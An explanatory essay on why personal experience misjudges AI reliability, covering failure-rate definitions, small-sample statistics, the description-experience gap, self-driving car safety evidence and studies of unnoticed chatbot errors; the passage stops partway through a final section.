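# Why individual user experience systematically misjudges the reliability of AI systems

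## What a reliability figure means and what a user can see of it

AI systems such as ChatGPT sometimes make mistakes when they answer questions, draft text, write computer code and carry out longer tasks, so users have to decide how far to rely on them. Many judge by their own experience and by what colleagues, friends and strangers online report. Developers and researchers instead run the system on a large set of requests and count the errors. The two methods can give quite different estimates of reliability, and chance explains only part of the difference. Ordinary use also has features that bias a person's estimate, some downward and some upward.

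### Failures and the requests behind them

A failure here means a response or completed task that does not do what the user needed, whether or not the user notices. For example, an invented legal citation is a failure from the moment a user pastes it into a letter, even if nobody looks it up. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the methods of traditional software engineering to these models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Zhao distinguishes actual failures from judgements that a failure occurred, because whoever is judging can miss failures and can also mark acceptable answers as wrong.

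The failure rate is the share of requests that fail, and reliability is one minus that rate, so a system that fails on 5% of requests is 95% reliable. Engineers also use the word in a wider sense. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. That probability falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of ten good answers in a row is only about 60% if failures are independent. Here, "reliability" means the per-request figure unless otherwise stated.

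A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models answered similar shares correctly, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. Their failure rates are therefore 76% and 78% for a user who gets nothing out of "I don't know", but 75% and 26% for one who is content to look elsewhere for an answer.

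A single rate also gives every failure the same weight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy lumps harmless formatting errors together with catastrophic actions such as deleting files. A single rate also can't distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, although a user can plan around predictable failures.

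Even with failure defined, a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated set of requests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. If each score is taken as the share of work done correctly, the same model has failure rates of about 2%, 43% and 59%. The announcement also reports a rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

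A reliability figure is also incomplete without the conditions of the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the hallucination figure was first 4.2%, fell to 2% later the same afternoon, and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items, without which a reader cannot tell how much of such a change is noise. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness (the tools and software around the model) and 63% with the standard one. OpenAI notes that its scores are the best at any effort setting, and that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently from the versions it tested.

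These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring procedure. They are useful for comparing models, but their builders choose the tasks and often choose hard ones. Zhao likens such benchmarks to the tests programmers run to expose faults, which give little information about how often a fault will affect users. The classic evidence is a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

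Hard tasks make a benchmark's failure rate higher than most users would see, while tidy wording makes it lower. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven models on coding tasks, using both the original problem statements and sparse requests like those real users write, and all seven completed fewer tasks from the sparse requests. Difficulty also affects comparisons between models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a benchmark full of easy questions can show two models nearly tied when they differ clearly on the harder questions that someone cares about. So neither an official score nor a user's own impression directly measures that user's failure rate.

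A set of requests can also mislead because of selection bias, which is error that arises when the cases one sees were not drawn at random from the cases that matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a factuality test built from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in everyday use, and warns against reading them as everyday rates. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes the same kind of test, along with a forecast of rule-breaking answers that has a better basis for estimating a rate. For the forecast, OpenAI sampled uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The sample still left out conversations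 with images, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Stories about failures also don't include a count of the uses that went well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, and that incident counts can't be converted into rates unless someone has recorded the amount of use. A thousand failures would be a rate of 10% in ten thousand requests and 0.1% in a million.

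### From everyone's failure rate to one user's

The aggregate failure rate is the failure rate across all users' requests or across a whole benchmark. The personal failure rate is one user's long-run failure rate, given their tasks, wording, language and version of the product. The two can differ considerably even when everyone uses the same model, because people ask for different things.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show this with two sets of reading questions. OpenAI's older GPT-4o answered 91% of yes/no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55% of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If one user asks nine yes/no questions for every multiple-choice question and another does the reverse, GPT-4o's weighted failure rate is about 13% for the first user and about 41% for the second. With Sonnet 4.5 the rates are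 roughly 11% and 15%. The researchers made up these mixes to test their method and did not measure them from real users, but the same calculation works for any mix.

The same calculation works for any number of task types. Call the user *u* and number the types of task *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The personal failure rate is then

$$F_u = \sum_k w_{u,k} \, f_{u,k}$$

Here *w* is the share of this user's requests that are of type *k*. The shares add up to one and together form the user's task mix, which software engineers call an operational profile. The chance that a request of that type fails for this user is *f*. It is labeled by user as well as by task type because two people with the same kind of task may word it differently or write in different languages. The large sigma means "add up over all types".

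A user does not observe *F*. What the user can observe is the noticed failure rate, the share of requests that fail and that the user recognises as failures:

$$N_u = \sum_k w_{u,k} \, f_{u,k} \, d_{u,k}$$

Here *d* is the chance that the user notices a failure of type *k* after it happens. Since *d* is at most one, the noticed rate cannot exceed the true rate.

### The running example: 200 requests in three months

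If a user makes 200 requests in three months and their true failure rate is 5%, the expected number of failures is 200 × 0.05 = 10. This is the average over many such users, and any one of them may have more or fewer.

A 5% failure rate is realistic. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 models in 2025, it published error rates for real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on, in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. At least one major incorrect claim appeared in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, 11.6% of those from the faster gpt-5-main, and 20.6% of those from the older GPT-4o. These figures count only major factual errors, and a response can fail a user in other ways, so the full failure rates were probably higher. Because models have changed since, 5% is a round number here rather than an estimate for any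 current product.

The table shows one way in which a rate of 5% could come about. All its figures are invented.

| Type of request | Requests | Chance of failure | Expected failures | Chance of noticing a failure | Expected noticed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting emails | 100 | 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Factual questions | 60 | 5% | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 40 | 15% | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
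| All requests | 200 | 5% | 10 | 63% | 6.3 |

This user would notice about six failures in 200 requests and might conclude that the system fails about 3% of the time. The user would also misjudge which kinds of request are risky, because factual questions account for three of the ten failures but fewer than one in ten of those the user notices.

Experience is the best guide it can be when every user faces the same failure rate, sees every failure and chooses tasks at random from everything that people ask of the system. In the formulas, *f* no longer depends on the user, every *d* equals one, and each user's task mix matches everyone else's apart from chance. The aggregate, personal and noticed rates are then all 5%, and a user who counts ten failures in 200 requests has found the correct rate for everyone. Under these assumptions, only chance can make a user's estimate wrong. The following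 sections start with errors due to chance and then drop the assumptions one by one.

### Why the error can run in both directions

Missed failures lower a user's estimate of the failure rate, but users also mistake good answers for bad ones, which raises it, so they don't always trust AI systems too much. If the user in the table wrongly rejects 2% of the 190 good responses, that adds about four false alarms to the six real failures noticed. The user then counts ten failures and estimates the rate at 5%, which is correct only because the two errors cancel.

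A user's mix of tasks can make their estimate of the system's overall reliability too high or too low, even when the estimate is accurate for their own use. Someone who uses the system only for spreadsheet formulas would see it fail 15% of the time and be right to call it unreliable for that purpose. But that verdict would badly mislead a friend who wants help with emails, where the failure rate is 1%.

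People also start with a prior, which is what they believe about a rate before seeing new outcomes. The more firmly they hold it, the less new outcomes change their estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express that firmness as a number of imaginary past observations. Suppose a sceptic expects 15% of requests to fail, as firmly as if that belief rested on 100 earlier requests. After seeing 10 failures in 200 new requests, the sceptic should estimate a failure rate of (15 + 10) / (100 + 200), or about 8%. An enthusiast who expects 1%, just as firmly, should estimate (1 + 10) / 300, or a little under 4%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet one estimate is above the true 5% and the other is below it.

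Such beliefs are well calibrated when confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Rabanser and colleagues apply this idea to an AI system's stated confidence. The system should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The same test applies to users. A user who feels 95% sure of a system's answers when 80% are right will let errors through. A user who feels 80% sure when 95% are right will spend time checking sound work or give up on useful help.

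These beliefs then shape the user's later experience. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, start from the observation that people decide where to use a model after a few interactions with it, which may leave them overconfident or underconfident. The task mix *w* in the formula therefore depends partly on what the user already believes. Overconfidence is easier to correct than underconfidence. A user who trusts the system too much with spreadsheets keeps using it for them and will sooner or later notice some of the failures. But a user who wrongly decides that it can't handle spreadsheets stops asking, and so never sees the successes that would have corrected the mistake.

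## How little a few hundred uses can show

Even when every user faces the same failure rate and notices every failure, luck alone can give them very different impressions of the same product over a few hundred requests.

### The chance of a clean record

If a fraction *p* of requests fail, each request succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. When requests are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is

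$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 1%, 61% of users have seen no failures after 50 uses, and 13% have seen none after 200. The table shows the share of users who have seen no failures at this and other rates.

| Failure rate | 10 uses | 50 uses | 200 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% | under 0.01% |
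| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A user who has seen no failures in 200 uses can safely reject a failure rate of 5%. But the same record barely helps them tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, because most users would see no failures in 200 uses at either rate.

Small samples also make the typical estimate too low. If users each have 50 uses at a failure rate of 1%, 61% of them will see no failures and, going by their own count, put the rate at zero. Another 31% will see one failure, which already puts their estimate at 2%, and the remaining 9% will go higher, so nobody will arrive at 1%. The average of all these estimates is right, but most users are too optimistic, and the minority who are too pessimistic are off by more on average.

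### The rule of three

A user with a clean record can still work out how bad the system might be. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a run of *n* clean uses would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n. That is about 6% after 50 uses and about 1.5% after 200. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a user would need 3,000 uses in a row without a failure, which would take almost four years at the running example's pace of 200 requests every three months.

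The bound is the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. Fifty uses without a failure could come from a system that fails once in 20 requests or once in a million.

### The spread among users who do see failures

The user in the running example should expect ten failures in 200 requests. The standard deviation of the count, a measure of how far it typically is from the average, is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. Only about 13% of such users see exactly ten failures, while about 97% see between 4 and 16, a range of roughly two standard deviations either side of ten. One user may therefore see a failure rate of 2% and another 8%, although both use the same system in the same way.

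A user who has counted ten failures in 200 requests can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is between about 2.4% and 9%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars for the American research organisation RAND, gives a formula in which the precision of an estimated low failure rate depends only on the number of failures observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, failures. At a failure rate of 5%, seeing that many would take around 1,900 requests, or more than two years of use in the running example. At 1%, it would take 9,600 requests, or about twelve years.

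Comparing two models takes more data still, because both counts are uncertain. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their failure rates. The number of requests that each model needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good models would appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of the specified size four times in five. By this formula, telling a model that is 95% reliable from one that is 97% reliable takes about 1,500 requests to each.

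A user who tries each model on 200 requests has only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference. Roughly one such user in eight would see more failures from the better model, and with 50 requests per model, more than one in five would. These users may sincerely report that the worse model is more reliable.

Large differences are much easier to see. OpenAI reports major factual errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 11.6% of gpt-5-main's, so a user who caught every error could tell the two apart with about 250 responses from each. Small differences between good models are hard to detect. Telling a 99.5% success rate from a 99.7% one takes about 15,600 requests to each model, ten times as many as telling 95% from 97%, although the better model has 40% fewer failures in both pairs.

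### Why similar requests count for less

These calculations assume requests are independent, but a person's requests often aren't. Someone who asks for ten formulas for the same spreadsheet may get ten bad ones if the model misreads the layout, or ten good ones if it doesn't. The ten outcomes then provide little more information about the model's reliability than one would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If requests come in batches of *m*, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of ρ (zero when they are independent, one when they always agree), then *n* requests are worth only

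$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that the 200 requests in the running example come in 20 batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.3. That value is invented, but it isn't extreme. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 requests are worth about 54. The user should still expect ten failures, but the plausible range widens from 4–16 to roughly 0–22.

If the correlation is one, the user has in effect made only 20 requests. About 36% of users would then see no failures in all 200 requests, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 if the requests were independent. So a heavy user with a narrow routine can have less evidence than the number of requests suggests, even about that routine.

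### What a clean record should do to a belief

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, takes into account what the user knew beforehand. The sceptic and the enthusiast used a version called the beta-binomial update when they combined imaginary past requests with real ones.

A user who starts with a prior worth *a* failures and *b* successes has what statisticians write as a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution over the possible failure rates. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After *x* failures in *n* new uses, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), and its mean is

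$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

A user with the prior Beta(2, 38) expects 5% of requests to fail and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 40 earlier requests. After 50 uses without a failure, the distribution is Beta(2, 88), with a mean of 2 / 90, or 2.2%. It is reasonable for the user to more than halve the estimate after 50 good answers, but not to conclude that the system never fails. The user should still put the chance of at least one failure in the next 50 uses at 59%.

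If the next request fails, the estimate rises from 2.2% to 3 / 91, or 3.3%. One failure reverses a good part of the drop that followed 50 successes, and it should, because failures are rare enough for each one to carry a lot of information. People often update by more or less than this, but the formula gives a standard for measuring their error.

Suppose another user also expected a 5% failure rate, but was as confident in that figure as if it came from 400 earlier requests. After the same 50 uses without a failure, this user's estimate would fall only to 4.4%.

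### How people choose when they have only a small sample

Psychologists have studied people in almost this position. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew a random payoff from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for money.

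In one problem, students chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, with nothing otherwise. Among those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled it. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction we would expect if students who learned from experience gave the rare outcome too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

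Small samples explain much of why the students gave rare outcomes too little weight. The median student pressed the two buttons 15 times in total, about seven times each. Across the problems, an average of 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In a problem where one gamble paid 32 points with a probability of 10%, 18 of 25 students never saw the 32. Students also seemed to give more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

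The main reply came from Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. According to prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the proportions each student had actually seen, instead of the true probabilities, and found that most choices then agreed with the theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the probabilities closely tracked the proportions they had seen (median correlation 0.97). On this account, the students judged their samples well, but the proportions in those samples differed from the true probabilities.

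Later work has confirmed that small samples matter but has not settled what else contributes to the gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it nearly vanished when both were risky. In 36% of trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared in the person's sample. Small samples were the largest single cause, but a gap remained even in trials where the observed frequencies nearly matched the true probabilities.

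In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) tried to separate the causes of the gap in an experiment with 198 people. Some participants saw every card in a 40-card deck, so their sample matched the deck exactly, while others saw only 18 cards. The experiment also varied whether participants had an on-screen record of the cards and whether they knew they had seen the whole deck. The overall gap was 9.35 points. Of the causes tested one at a time, only under-representation of the rare outcome in the sample had a statistically significant effect on choices. When the samples were accurate, people generally gave rare outcomes too much weight, whether they had read about them or seen them. There was weaker evidence that memory also contributed.

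Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, find that the gap changes direction once sampling bias is removed. So there is good support for the claim that small samples cause most of the gap, but researchers disagree even about the direction of the rest.

These were gambles for small sums, and every outcome was visible. The part of the gap that comes from small samples should also apply to AI systems, because it follows from the arithmetic of rare events without any assumption about psychology. If so, someone who has read that 5% of answers contain a serious error will often be more careful than someone who has had 20 good answers from the same system. The part of the gap that comes from weighting is too uncertain to support a similar prediction.

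### Self-driving cars

Serious crashes are so rare that even a company's whole test fleet may not drive far enough to measure their rate. In 2013, the American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

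That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, and showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion. More common events require far less driving. For reported injuries, the minimum is only 3.9 million miles, again assuming a perfect record.

Two criticisms of the study came up in an exchange between safety engineers, but neither reduces the required mileage. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the study overlooks aerospace work on the same problem from almost 25 years earlier. Phil Koopman calls it dated because researchers have since explored many limits to such calculations.

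When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had passed 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars and 1,026 for human drivers. A count of 185 is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study, also reports a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

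There is less evidence about more severe crashes. Waymo's earlier figures, for about 220 million miles up to March 2026, show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 94% reduction, which implies about three for Waymo's cars and 50 for human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 9 over that distance, so the rate is very uncertain, although even the top of the range is far below 50. The fleet has only now driven about the minimum distance that Kalra and Paddock said would be needed to judge its death rate, even with no deaths. At the 2013 human rate, 270 million miles would bring about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the record doesn't show how safe they would be in other conditions.

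One person's experience is very small compared with these numbers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. A passenger who took two a day that month would have taken 60 of them.

Suppose someone owns a self-driving car and travels 12,000 miles a year in it. If the car is as safe as Waymo's figures imply, the owner has a 92% chance of going ten years without a crash that injures anyone. If it is only as safe as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, the chance is still 63%. An owner who initially thought the two equally likely should, after ten years without such a crash, put the chance that the car is the safer kind at only 59%.

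Kalra and Paddock observe that the safety of self-driving cars becomes harder to assess as the cars improve. The same applies to any system, because the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures a person can expect to see. That number is *np*, where *n* is the number of uses and *p* is the true failure rate. When *p* is low, the typical error in the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is about 1/√(*np*). With 200 uses, this error is about 30% at a failure rate of 5% and 70% at 1%. At 0.1%, the user should expect only 0.2 failures, and the estimate is close to worthless.

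After 200 uses without a failure, a user can tell that failures are uncommon, which may be enough for rewriting emails. When a single failure can do serious harm, as with a wrong drug dose or a deleted database, the user also needs to know whether the system fails once in a thousand uses or once in ten thousand. Improving a system from the first rate to the second removes nine-tenths of its failures. Yet among users who each made 200 requests, 82% would have seen no failures before the improvement, and 98% would see none after it.

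## Failures that users do not notice

We have assumed so far that users recognise every failure, but in practice they miss many. If the user in the running example notices one failure in five, they see only two of the ten failures in 200 requests, and a system that fails 5% of the time seems to fail 1% of the time.

A spotless record then becomes quite likely. About 13% of such users will notice no failures at all in 200 requests, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 if they noticed everything. The rule of three also needs a correction, because 3/*n* limits only the noticed failure rate. If *d* is the chance of noticing a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate itself is

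$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

For 200 uses and *d* = 0.2, the bound is 7.5% rather than 1.5%.

More use doesn't solve the problem. After 2,000 requests, the same user would, on average, have noticed 20 of 100 failures. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate based on those 20 is about 0.6% to 1.5%, well below the true 5%. More requests reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to missed failures, so the user becomes more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

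Unnoticed failures also distort comparisons between products. Suppose an old system fails on 10% of requests and users catch half of its mistakes. Its successor fails on 5%, but its mistakes look more convincing, so users catch only one in five. The rate of failures that users notice drops from 5% to 1%, so they would report a fivefold improvement even though the actual failure rate had only halved.

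### What it takes to notice a failure

Users can notice a failure because they know enough to see that the answer is wrong, because they check it against something else, or because the mistake has a consequence that reaches them. If these happen independently, with chances *k*, *c* and *r*, the chance of noticing is

$$d = 1-(1-k)(1-c)(1-r)$$

A user who recognises 10% of failures on sight, catches 5% by checking and learns of 6% from their consequences would notice about 20% in all. These figures are invented, but each of the real rates might be low for obvious reasons.

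People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who wants an email rewritten can judge the result by reading it, but someone who asks about another country's tax rules usually can't. For its September 2026 report *How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI. Sixty-two of them named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected the most common answer to be a lack of time. Some participants without a technical background couldn't tell good code from bad as Claude led them through a software project, and one watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. Most participants had used AI daily for at least six months, so newer users may well find checking harder.

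A consequence helps a user notice an AI system's failure only if it appears soon and the user can trace it to the system. A spreadsheet formula with a missing bracket produces an error message at once. Bad advice about a pension may cost money years later, when the user no longer remembers where the advice came from. Other consequences are visible only to someone else. A manager who spots an invented statistic in a report may trust its author less and never mention it.

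*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn about an AI assistant when they aren't shown the correct answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the correct answer and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a gap the researchers treat as no real difference.

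Even an assistant that was wrong every time went undetected, though five conversations are not many and the questions were hard. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two answers got only 47% right. But many users are in the same position when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

### How often users react to a failure

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in 100,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled at random from the English conversations in WildChat, a public dataset whose users received free access in exchange for the release of their anonymised conversations. Before sampling, they removed immediate refusals and attempts to misuse the system. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each conversation and found a failure in 63% of them.

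| Type of failure | What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | Gave no overt sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | Corrected the system, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | | 62,557 | 100% |

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, which can overlap. Three are especially common, and each occurs in more conversations than visible failure does:

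- In the walkaway, the most common of all, the user stops writing although the request is unresolved.
- In the silent mismatch, the system answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't object.
- In the confidence trap, the system states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

The rarer patterns include conversations that drift off the subject, go in circles or only partly recover from an error, and conversations in which the system contradicts itself. Only ten conversations fell into the leftover category for failures with no clear explanation.

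The 79% can include failures that users noticed, because someone who sees that an answer is useless and turns to a search engine leaves the same record as someone who believes it and pastes it into a report. Both count as walkaways. The confidence trap is better evidence of unnoticed failure, because the user often builds on the false claim.

Conversations with only one user message also inflate the figure. They make up 63% of the total, and they contain no later message in which the user could complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share falls to 50%. That figure also has a selection bias, because complaining requires another message, which puts the conversation in the longer group.

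Users showed some reaction in 21% of the failed conversations, counting both visible and mixed failures. This is close to the one in five in the running example, but is best treated as a rough minimum for how often users notice failures, since users who said nothing may have noticed too. The 21% also can't be applied directly to single requests. A conversation with ten requests and one bad answer counts as failed, so 63% is not a failure rate per request.

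The labels themselves are also somewhat uncertain. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations to work out the categories, but AI models did the labelling. To test its consistency, they had Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label the same 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed on the type of failure in 94% of cases when both worked from the same short list of warning signs, but in only 86% when each read the conversations directly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals one when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Part of the high agreement therefore probably comes from giving both models the same list, and the models can also agree on a wrong label.

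The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much weaker models. Potts and Sudhof therefore had four newer models answer the requests from 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The fall is convincing evidence of progress because the requests and the labelling method were the same, but its size is less certain. Potts and Sudhof trust their labels partly because Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the models behind WildChat. In the rerun, however, it judged its own answers and those of models of similar ability, so it may have missed mistakes that it would make itself. The rerun also provides almost no evidence about whether users now notice more failures, because no user saw the new answers, so none could object to them.

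The starting rate of 41.7% is hard to reconcile with the 63% for the full sample. If 41.7% of all one-message conversations failed, about 98% of the longer ones must also have failed for the total to reach 63%. Longer conversations give a system more chances to fail, but 98% is implausibly high, so neither rate is likely to be precise.

### Why wrong answers look right

If wrong answers read differently from right ones, users could catch them without any special knowledge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell them apart. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 answers with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

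Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, participants would rate the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities could therefore have helped warn readers of likely errors, but readers received very little of that information.

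Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and the same trust would be less misplaced in a system that is right 95% of the time. Participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because it means that readers would struggle to spot even the occasional error of a good system.

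In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. People judged the answers better when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence.

Even people whose job is to find faults can miss errors in fluent answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

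A friendly manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one question and received false information. They found this information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger is more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

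Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone hides errors in particular or makes people believe everything more readily. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used both right and wrong answers. In that study, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right about half of them. The chatbot's tone was neutral for some participants and warm for others, with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. When it was right, the estimated effect was about as large but fell just short of statistical significance. A warm tone thus seems to raise trust in general, which makes errors harder to catch.

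An available answer can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

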